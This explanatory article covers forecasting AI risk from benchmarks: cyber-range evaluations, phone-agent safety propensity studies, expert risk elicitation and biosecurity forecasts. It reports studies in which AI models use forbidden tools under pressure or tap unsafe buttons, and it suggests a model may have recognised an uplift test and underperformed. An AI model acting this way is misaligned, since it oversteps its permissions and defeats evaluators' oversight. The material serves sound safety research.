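The best published results on SWE-bench Verified were a little over 80% by then. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the same model scored about 74% on the benchmark's public comparison, in which every model uses the same simple agent. The high forecast was therefore about six points too high, and the low one about 20 points too low. Elicitation made much less difference than expected, probably because developers had trained newer models to use tools and reason at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored this kind of reasoning and might be too cautious. Faulty tasks in the benchmark may also have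 held down the highest scores.

The Cybench forecasts are harder to check. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges when given ten attempts at each. That is above both forecasts, but allowing ten attempts raises the score, so the result only suggests that the forecasts were too low.

These errors could come from either step, since the method had to forecast Elo before it could forecast the benchmarks. Putting the models' actual Elo ratings into the fitted S-curves would separate the two. If the predictions then matched the benchmark results, only the Elo forecast was wrong. If they still missed, the relationship between Elo and benchmark scores had changed, and measuring Elo would not have been enough to correct the forecast.

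Some of these data support only imprecise forecasts. For RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning, the team forecast that AI agents would match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability with short and long tasks. Each short task tests a single skill, while the long tasks require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack on a cyber range. On one of these ranges, The Last Ones, the model has to complete a 32-step takeover of a corporate network (Folkerts et al., 2026). AISI estimates that this would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder.

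An agent must be much more reliable to complete a long attack than to complete a single step. If each step succeeded independently with a probability of 90%, an agent would complete all 32 steps only 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would complete them 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these exact figures don't apply, but a modest improvement in underlying skill could still make complete takeovers go from very rare to common. Evaluators who also record how many steps a model completes get an earlier warning than those who count only full takeovers.

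Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on short exercises and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of the model completed the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, yet models solved it later than the 32-step range, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty.

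Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88% at the 95% confidence level. If the Mythos version and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the task, a gap at least as large as six against three, in either direction, would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. A forecaster needs many more attempts per model to fit a curve through these results, and each attempt at a 20-hour task is expensive.

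In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the tasks models can complete would become 2.8 times as long at the old rate and 5.9 times as long at the new one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 2026 models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

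Those trends predict hacking ability from the date, so their errors are further evidence that nobody can reliably forecast the driver, but not that the link between general capability and hacking has changed. A forecaster could test the link by fitting it to older models, entering the measured general scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and comparing the predicted hacking results with the actual ones. If both models did much better than predicted, hacking ability would be growing faster than general ability. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* note that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests. Two companies reaching a similar level suggests a broad advance more than a peculiarity of one model.

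An AISI test of an open-weight model gives clearer evidence that short and long tasks need separate links. The model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short cyber tasks, but only about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the long ranges. A forecaster who had seen only the short-task results would have overestimated the model's ability to carry out a whole attack.

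The comparison also gives a more recent estimate of how long dangerous skills take to reach open models. AISI put this open model four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But even the long ranges are simulations, and AISI cautions that they don't show how models would perform against defended company networks.

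### What a model can do and what it chooses to do

A general score is much less informative about a model's *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) examined this in AI agents that operate a phone for the user, using 700 moments from real phone use at which the next action could be harmful. For example, a user asks the agent to download a song, and the screen demands payment for a subscription. Stopping to ask the user is safe, and tapping the subscription button is unsafe. Tapping somewhere irrelevant also does no harm, but only because the agent failed to do anything useful.

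The researchers scored eight models on 684 of these moments and on ordinary phone tasks:

| Model | Success on ordinary phone tasks | Relevant action, safe or unsafe | Safe choices among relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 73.4% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 65.8% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 50.7% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
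| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 45.9% | 37.9% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 52.0% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 28.5% | 66.7% |

Success on ordinary tasks correlated at 0.906 with producing a relevant action, but only at 0.239 with choosing the safe one. Tang and colleagues conclude that testing general ability can't replace a separate safety test.

The contrast between those correlations depends heavily on AutoGLM 9B, by far the weakest model. Without it, the correlations in the table become 0.79 and 0.71. Eight models are too few to show that capability and safe choices are unrelated, and among the seven other than AutoGLM 9B, the more capable ones tended to choose more safely.

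Comparing individual models supports the conclusion more strongly. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same success rate on ordinary tasks, although the researchers scored Claude's clicks on those tasks more leniently because of a systematic offset. When the models took a relevant action, Claude chose the safe one 88% of the time and MobileAgent 31%. Each figure comes from hundreds of decisions, so chance can't explain the gap. A forecaster who predicted both models' behaviour from their scores on ordinary tasks would have been badly wrong about at least one.

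A weak model can look safer than it is. AutoGLM took the unsafe action in only 9.5% of cases, but mainly because it did nothing useful in 71.5% of them. When it took a relevant action, it chose the unsafe one a third of the time. If it learned to operate a phone as well as Gemini and still chose the unsafe action at that rate, its overall rate of unsafe actions would rise to about 24%. When Tang and colleagues took away the models' view of the screen in another test, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate of useless ones rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

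*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured models' propensity to use forbidden tools, separately from their ability. The researchers gave 12 models simulated tasks in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, each with a permitted tool and a forbidden one for the same job. The permitted tool always returned an error. The models then received up to 12 messages that increased the pressure on them, for instance by citing a deadline or financial losses. The researchers counted how often each model used the forbidden tool at any point.

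The rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with the models' Elo ratings was about 0.10 in size, which is too weak to be useful for forecasting. The paper is inconsistent about whether more capable models did slightly better or slightly worse. With 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The rates apply only to situations in which the permitted way never works, so they don't show how often models would break rules in ordinary use.

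Even a direct measurement of propensity may not carry over to other conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash used a forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios without pressure and 77.8% under pressure, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 3.6% to 12.2%. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the instructions still warned against using the tool and described the consequences.

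A forecast of unsafe behaviour therefore needs two estimates:

P(unsafe action) = P(relevant action) × P(unsafe choice | relevant action)

A general capability score can help predict how often a future model will be able to carry out a dangerous task. Whether it chooses to do so depends on its training and the situation, so evaluators have to test each new model under the conditions in which people will use it. They can't do that until the model exists, which limits the warning time for this part of the forecast to the time between testing and first use.

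## From benchmark results to the probability of harm

Forecasting harm from a model's success rate on simulated attacks also requires estimates of how many criminals use the model, how often they attack and how much damage a successful attack does. Because there are so few past AI harms to count, the research group SaferAI divides the link between benchmark results and harm into parts small enough to estimate separately, using expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in six steps. In December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to cyberattacks.

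### SaferAI's six steps

The first step is to choose scenarios, since nobody can model every possible attack. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. For cyberattacks the group chose nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

The group then breaks each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. It splits the probability of success into a probability for each stage of the attack, and every stage has to succeed.

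The third step is to estimate a baseline for each quantity, assuming AI gives attackers no useful help. For cyberattacks, the figures come from crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so even the baseline success rates are uncertain.

Next, the group picks *key risk indicators*, the measurements that determine the value of each quantity. A good indicator is relevant to the attack, credible, far from saturation, and made up of tasks with a clear order of difficulty. The group considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept Cybench, which has 40 exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Neither tests how well a model can deceive people, though some of the nine attacks depend on deception.

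In the fifth step, experts estimate each quantity for several levels of the indicator. An expert might estimate that criminals have a 25% chance of succeeding at one stage without AI, and a 35% chance with a model that can solve a certain benchmark task. The difference of 10 percentage points is the model's *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task from access to an AI system. Together these estimates form the link, and the hardest task a model can solve is the state of the driver.

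Finally, a computer combines the estimates. In the cyber study, each expert gave a best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers. Their simulation picked one expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of annual damage.

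Taking all the values from one expert at a time changes the simulation's results. Suppose one expert thinks that AI multiplies both attempts and success by 1.2, and another thinks it multiplies both by 2, so their combined multipliers are 1.44 and 4. A simulation that drew each quantity from a random expert would give 2.4 half the time, which neither expert believes, and would give 4 a quarter of the time instead of half.

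### Expected harm

The quantities combine in a simple formula:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm per success.

In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year. The attack has three stages, with success probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40%, so the probability that an attempt succeeds is P = 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 5%. Each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is 1,000 × 5% × $200,000 = $10 million a year.

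Suppose AI raises the probability of the middle stage from 25% to 35% and changes nothing else. P becomes 7%, and the expected harm becomes $14 million. If the higher success rate also attracts more criminals and attempts rise to 1,500, the expected harm is 1,500 × 7% × $200,000 = $21 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $5 million and the higher success rate alone $4 million, but together they add $11 million because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

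An evaluator who measured only the success rate would report a 40% increase in harm when the true increase was 110%. But estimating how many criminals AI will attract is much harder than estimating how much it will help them with a technical task, because no benchmark measures criminals' decisions.

### The pilot of March 2025

Before building full models, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the elicitation on a single stage of one scenario, in which a cybercrime group attacks a large American company. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, they asked experts to estimate the probability that the group succeeds in developing and deploying malicious software, given that it has already completed the earlier stages. Professional forecasters in another study had put this probability at 25% without AI.

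The experts considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest the criminals' model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it in a small group and revise the estimate.

Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two could not attend and two more left halfway through. The other seven answered every question, but the team excluded two for misunderstanding what was asked, so the figures for the harder tasks come from five people.

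They put the probability of success at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. In the invented example, that would raise P from 5% to between 8% and 13%.

The second range is wide mostly because the two discussion groups disagreed. One group thought many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. The other thought the exercises are isolated puzzles and real attacks are messy, so the model would help only a little. On the second task, the first group's final estimates ran from 35% to 45%, and the second group's from 27% to 28%.

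The five people also provide less evidence than five independent opinions would. Each group settled on its own argument, so the pilot is closer to a sample of two. On the fourth task, for example, one member of the first group began at 40% and the other two at 55% and 60%. After the discussion, all three were between 55% and 60%.

The order of the tasks may also have affected the answers. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task. But two of the five lowered theirs on the third task, even though the fastest human team had taken three times as long on it as on the second. One of them said the third task was more tedious but needed less creativity. Solving time is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a model's skill would help a criminal.

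A larger panel would reduce the statistical error, but its members might still disagree about whether the exercises resemble real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of the same kind won't help. They recommend more detailed scenarios and uplift studies, in which some people attempt a realistic task with AI and others without it.

### Nine models of cyberattack

For the December study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The scenario has ten quantities, and each expert had to estimate every quantity at five levels of the indicator, making 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. They did this twice, with a discussion in between, using a version of the *Delphi* method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning.

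For the other scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles and asking it for the same kinds of estimates. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher than the baseline when criminals had full use of the best AI of the time, which could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The estimates were higher still for a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single quantity explained the increases across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

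The increases in seven of the nine scenarios are weak evidence that AI raises cyber risk, because the team deliberately left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. The two decreases, for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, are not reliable either. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even when the best guess goes up.

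The team's formula for unbounded quantities shows how. It sets the mean at (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 and a range from 5 to 100, which gives a mean of about 24. If a simulated expert's best guess with AI is 12, with a range from 8 to 20, the mean is under 13. The calculated risk falls by almost half even though the best guess rises by a fifth.

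In the ransomware scenario, simulated and human experts' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less uplift from a model that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense when that model can also solve all the easier ones.

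The human estimates may still be wrong. The nine experts also disagreed most about the quantities with no upper limit, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical model became more capable. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but only some of the nine consistently gave wide ranges, and others hardly ever did. One expert estimated a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

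Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and say that their results are not forecasts. They publish the numbers because specific estimates let experts find out exactly where they disagree. The pilot supports this, as it traced a wide range of estimates to one question, whether exercises resemble real attacks. The earlier methodology paper adds that numbers are easier to refute. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and no such increase appears in the crime figures, someone can investigate why.

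### Stages that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the success probabilities of an attack's stages gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds only if each one assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. Suppose half of all companies are badly protected and half are well protected, and an attack has five stages. Each stage succeeds 80% of the time against badly protected companies and 20% of the time against well protected ones. Averaged over all companies, each stage succeeds half the time, and 0.5⁵ is about 3%. But the true success rate is the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.2⁵, or about 16%. An attacker who has got through the first few stages is probably inside a badly protected company, where the remaining stages are easy too.

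Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts to assume that the preceding stage has succeeded. In the example, a perfectly consistent expert would answer 50% for the first stage, 68% for the second and almost 80% for the last. Experts probably can't make such adjustments reliably while also imagining an AI system that doesn't exist yet. If they adjust too little, the model will underestimate the risk both with and without AI, but the errors will partly cancel in the ratio of the two.

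### Cybench reaches its ceiling

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the top score at about 93% by July 2026 and rejects the benchmark as saturated.

A model much like the hypothetical one in the March 2025 pilot therefore now exists. The pilot's link between Cybench results and the probability of success gives criminals who use such a model a 40–65% chance at that one stage. It would give the same range for every stronger model, because Cybench has hardly any harder tasks left to tell them apart. The estimated risk would therefore level off while the models became more dangerous.

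SaferAI's method calls for unsaturated indicators, but Cybench saturated less than a year and a half after the pilot. Replacing it means asking the experts again, since their estimates were about particular Cybench tasks. Scores from models tested on both Cybench and a new benchmark could help convert the old estimates, but only for skill levels that Cybench could still measure. BountyBench, the other indicator in the December study, was still unsaturated according to Anterola and colleagues.

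### A common threshold for several companies

Anterola and colleagues replaced Cybench with the 32-step simulated network attack from the previous section. They wanted a minimum threshold that outsiders could check and that would apply to every AI company. The companies' cyber thresholds are hard to compare because Google DeepMind's is based on additional expected harm, OpenAI's is based on what a model can do, and Anthropic's policy had none. The proposal converts them all to expected harm.

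It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides that cost among ten kinds of attack and estimates how much more harm each would do if criminals could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. The estimated increases total $67.9 billion a year if the company offers the model to the public through its own servers.

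For any other way of releasing the model, the proposal multiplies that increase by a number s:

added harm = s × added harm with public access

Public access has an s of 1. Access for vetted customers has a lower s because fewer criminals get in, and open weights can have an s above 1 because users can remove the safeguards. In the invented example, AI added $11 million of harm. That increase would be $1.1 million if vetting customers reduced s to 0.1, and $16.5 million if open weights raised s to 1.5. The same benchmark score can therefore justify very different decisions, depending on who can use the model.

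Anterola and colleagues compare the results with $1 billion, a figure from California's law on advanced AI. Restrictions would have to reduce s to about 0.015 to keep the increase below that amount. They conclude that only internal use clearly meets this standard, and that access for vetted customers might meet it if independent audits showed that the vetting works.

The $67.9 billion estimate is less precise than it looks, because the team chose its own illustrative values for attacks and release conditions. The team's firmest conclusion is that public access would add more than $1 billion in damage a year. That requires AI to increase cybercrime by only 0.2%, which is plausible, but almost any useful new tool for criminals could do the same. The law's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The team acknowledges this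 difference and uses the figure only to indicate the order of magnitude.

Their proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar estimates. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. They require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the requirement. But the interval they chose meets this condition whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run would still be enough. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross the threshold in 40% of tests with ten attempts and 92% of tests with fifty. Requiring the lower end to exceed some small positive rate would solve this, though the team wanted to avoid defending a particular number.

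### Defenders use AI too

The $67.9 billion includes only what attackers gain, but companies can use the same models to find and repair flaws or to detect fraud. Anterola and colleagues note that about 73% of the increase comes from simple, common crimes such as phishing, where they believe defenders' AI is most advanced. If defenders prevented half of the added harm from those crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, the remaining $18.25 billion would come from more skilled attackers.

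This calculation assumes that defenders can at best cancel the harm that AI adds, but better defences would also stop some attacks that happen without AI. Because the baseline is $500 billion, defenders would offset the whole increase if AI helped them reduce existing cybercrime by about 14%. We therefore can't tell from these estimates whether public access to such a model makes cybercrime worse overall. They are more useful for deciding which crimes to watch and whose defences to improve first.

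A criminal can use a new model on the day it appears, while a hospital may need months to update its systems. Risk could therefore rise for a period even if defenders gain more in the end, and a single annual figure would not show this. The estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that AI adds attacks in proportion to the present number, and systems that attack without human help could add many more.

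### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological attacks and concluded that they had too little evidence for an estimate. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that N is close to zero, nobody has observed a complete success from which to estimate P, and h is hypothetical. Forecasters would be multiplying guesses together, without the new incidents that let them correct bad estimates in cybercrime. If experts' estimates for five unobserved stages could each be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of up to 243.

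The available tests also focus on the wrong stages. Several measure written knowledge, where models already score close to the maximum, while the practical stages, which depend on materials and hands-on skill, have few good tests or none. The overall probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of success at each stage. If AI made one stage certain to succeed, the total would double if that stage already succeeded half the time, but would rise by a factor of 50 if it had succeeded only 2% of the time. High scores on knowledge tests may therefore mean little for the overall risk while the practical stages remain difficult.

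However, those barriers could weaken as AI-based design tools and automated laboratories improve. They may also be lower than they look, because there may be more than one way to get past a stage. If two independent methods each work 10% of the time, someone who can try both has a 19% chance, so an estimate based on only one would be too low by almost half.

To set a biological threshold, Anterola and colleagues would need expert estimates, with ranges, of AI's uplift at each of the practical stages, and a widely accepted test that covers the whole process. They found neither. Leaving the number out is the better choice, because people would soon quote a figure from a published threshold without its caveats.

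### Predicting uplift trials from benchmarks

Uplift trials could replace some of the experts' guesses, but they can take months, by which time newer models are available. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to predict the result of a trial from cheaper benchmark scores:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

U is the uplift, meaning people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and each B is a model's score on one benchmark. Researchers would estimate the weights β from models tested both on the benchmarks and in human trials, then use the formula to predict uplift for new models. They would run further human trials as spot checks and whenever the predicted uplift exceeded a set limit. Different harms would need different benchmarks, such as biology exams or programming tests.

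Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted this formula, and there are hardly any data to fit it to. They list nine public evaluations of people or AI models on harmful tasks, but only five report a value for U. The values range from 0.94, meaning slightly worse performance with AI than without, to 2.5. The tasks and scoring differ, and several studies don't give the number of participants. The longest series on one task covers three Claude models, with values of 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97, which is too few results to determine the weights of several benchmarks.

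Anterola and colleagues report that the next model in that series, Claude Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful in such trials than Opus 4.5, although it scored higher on Anthropic's general capability index (152 compared with 145). A formula based on general ability would have predicted that it would be more helpful. The decline may be due to chance, since the trials were small, or the model may have recognised the test and performed below its ability. General ability may also be a poor predictor of how much a model helps people with this task.

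Larger trials of several models on the same task could distinguish between these explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest making trials large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. Fitting their formula would require far more participants, because it depends on differences as small as that between 1.82 and 1.97.

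## Conditional forecasts by experts and forecasters

When there are too few past cases to count and too few trials to fit a formula, forecasters can ask people directly how likely the harm would be if a particular measurement came out a certain way. SaferAI instead splits an attack into stages. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues consider expert judgement the critical source of estimates.

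### Asking the question

A usable question has a condition and an outcome that someone can check, each with a date. For example, if an AI system matches expert virologists on a certain test in early 2026, how likely is a large human-caused epidemic in 2028?

Write c for the condition coming true. Each forecaster estimates P(Y), P(c) and P(Y | c), and the remaining conditional forecast follows from those three:

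P(Y | not c) = [P(Y) − P(Y | c) · P(c)] / [1 − P(c)]

The unconditional forecast is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it must lie between them. Suppose someone gives the outcome a 1% chance overall, the condition a 20% chance, and the outcome a 10% chance if the condition holds. The condition and the outcome then have a 20% × 10% = 2% chance of occurring together, which is more than the outcome's 1% chance overall. The outcome's chance if the condition fails would have to be −1.25%, so at least one of the three answers must change.

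Researchers usually combine the answers by taking the median, which one extreme forecast can't move far. When the probabilities are small, the median and the mean can differ widely. If five forecasters give 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%. The median describes a typical member of the panel. But a decision-maker who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 10% outweighs the other four estimates combined.

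If every forecaster thinks the condition raises the risk, the medians will pass the coherence check whenever the individual answers do. But the median for each question may come from a different person, so anything calculated from several medians is only approximate. Medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. Across the forecasts that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected from AI experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

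### Conditional trees

Panel organizers also have to decide which conditions to ask about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the best early indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some date, often 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. They picked the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. They repeated this for two later dates, each time assuming the earlier events had happened. The result is a *conditional tree*, a chain of events with a revised forecast at each one. The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, which they later regretted.

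The team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each of a shortlist of 13. This time they did estimate P(c), so the team could rank the questions by *value of information*, the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to change her belief:

VOI = P(c) · KL(P(Y | c), P(Y)) + P(not c) · KL(P(Y | not c), P(Y))

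KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a forecast has moved from q to p:

KL(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

McCaslin and colleagues divided each forecaster's value of information (VOI) for a question by the highest VOI possible for that forecaster, which is the VOI of a question whose answer would completely settle the outcome. The result is the share of her uncertainty that the forecaster expects the answer to remove.

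The two forecasters from the first section both used a link of 40% and 10%. The first, who gave the high state a 10% chance, would expect a measurement of the driver to remove about 7% of her uncertainty. Her colleague, who gave it 60%, would expect about 10%. Suppose some other event would raise the first forecaster's forecast from 13% to 90%, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. She would expect learning whether it happened to remove only 0.4% of her uncertainty, so it ranks far below the measurement.

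The superforecasters' top question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. On average, they expected the answer to remove 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction. The figure for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites was 0.28%. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

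These superforecasters all put the risk of extinction below 1%, and they found questions about actual harm the most informative. A question about AI matching human intelligence scored only 0.14%. A measurement of general capability would therefore barely change their forecasts, while the harmful events that would change them leave much less time to act. The experts, who were more worried, gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had made AI safe. One group had eight people and the other eleven, so this difference may not hold more widely.

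The ranking also depends on how the forecasters link each indicator to the outcome. Someone who wrongly believes that a certain test result signals disaster will give it a high value of information, and a panel that shares the mistake will put a useless indicator at the top.

### The virology test

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how 13 hypothetical advances in AI would affect the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists' answers were similar.

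A forecaster who holds both views can give the condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% × 1.5% already equals 0.3%. Most of the panel expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, which is consistent with this limit.

In fact, AI had reached it by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in a test by the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The panel, which had answered months earlier, had misjudged the driver's timing by at least five years. But it had already supplied a forecast for this case, so a government could have raised its estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% on the day of the result without another survey.

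It is less clear whether 1.5% was the right figure. People who imagine a surprising advance tend to imagine others along with it. An expert who thought AI was years away from matching virologists may have imagined that by then it would also be a good guide to practical laboratory work. Suppose she gave that a 70% chance if the condition came true, and put the annual risk at 2% with such help and 0.33% without it. Her conditional forecast is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.33% = 1.5%. If AI does well on the test but is little help in the laboratory, her forecast should, by the same reasoning, return to 0.33%.

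The experts also considered safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to complete a dangerous laboratory task, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore thought that two measures available today would remove most of the added risk. No one has yet compared this judgement about the measures' effect with experience.

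### Forecasting a laboratory trial

In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from that summer, some of which lacked their usual biological safeguards. Participants had eight weeks to complete three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results came in.

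| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to make success much more common, but it did not. The percentages correspond to about five of 76 people succeeding without AI and four of 77 with it. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, so the median forecast of 27% was clearly too high.

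The trial provides much less evidence about uplift, the ratio of the two groups' success rates. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. Because so few novices succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the forecasters may still have been right about how much AI helps even though they were wrong about how many novices would succeed.

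The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result, perhaps because experts forget how hard it was to learn. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance, since none of the comparisons was statistically significant. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that when groups of human experts diverge, even the human baseline is uncertain. A panel of only virologists would have predicted a 40% success rate with AI, while a panel of only superforecasters would have predicted 16%.

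Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and how it would change if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the tasks, 0.7% if 25% succeeded while the internet-only group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half succeeded. Anyone who repeats the trial can use these forecasts to turn its result into an estimate of outbreak risk. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected success rates with AI of only 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

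### Whether people update as they said they would

People who make a conditional forecast commit to believing something later if the condition is met. If the condition is met and they don't believe it, either their earlier forecast was wrong or they are failing to learn from the evidence.

The two biological surveys seem to test whether forecasters update once a condition is met. The first panel's conditional forecasts implied a risk of 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. o3 had matched them four months before Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. But the median in the survey that followed was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline, so it looks as if nobody had updated.

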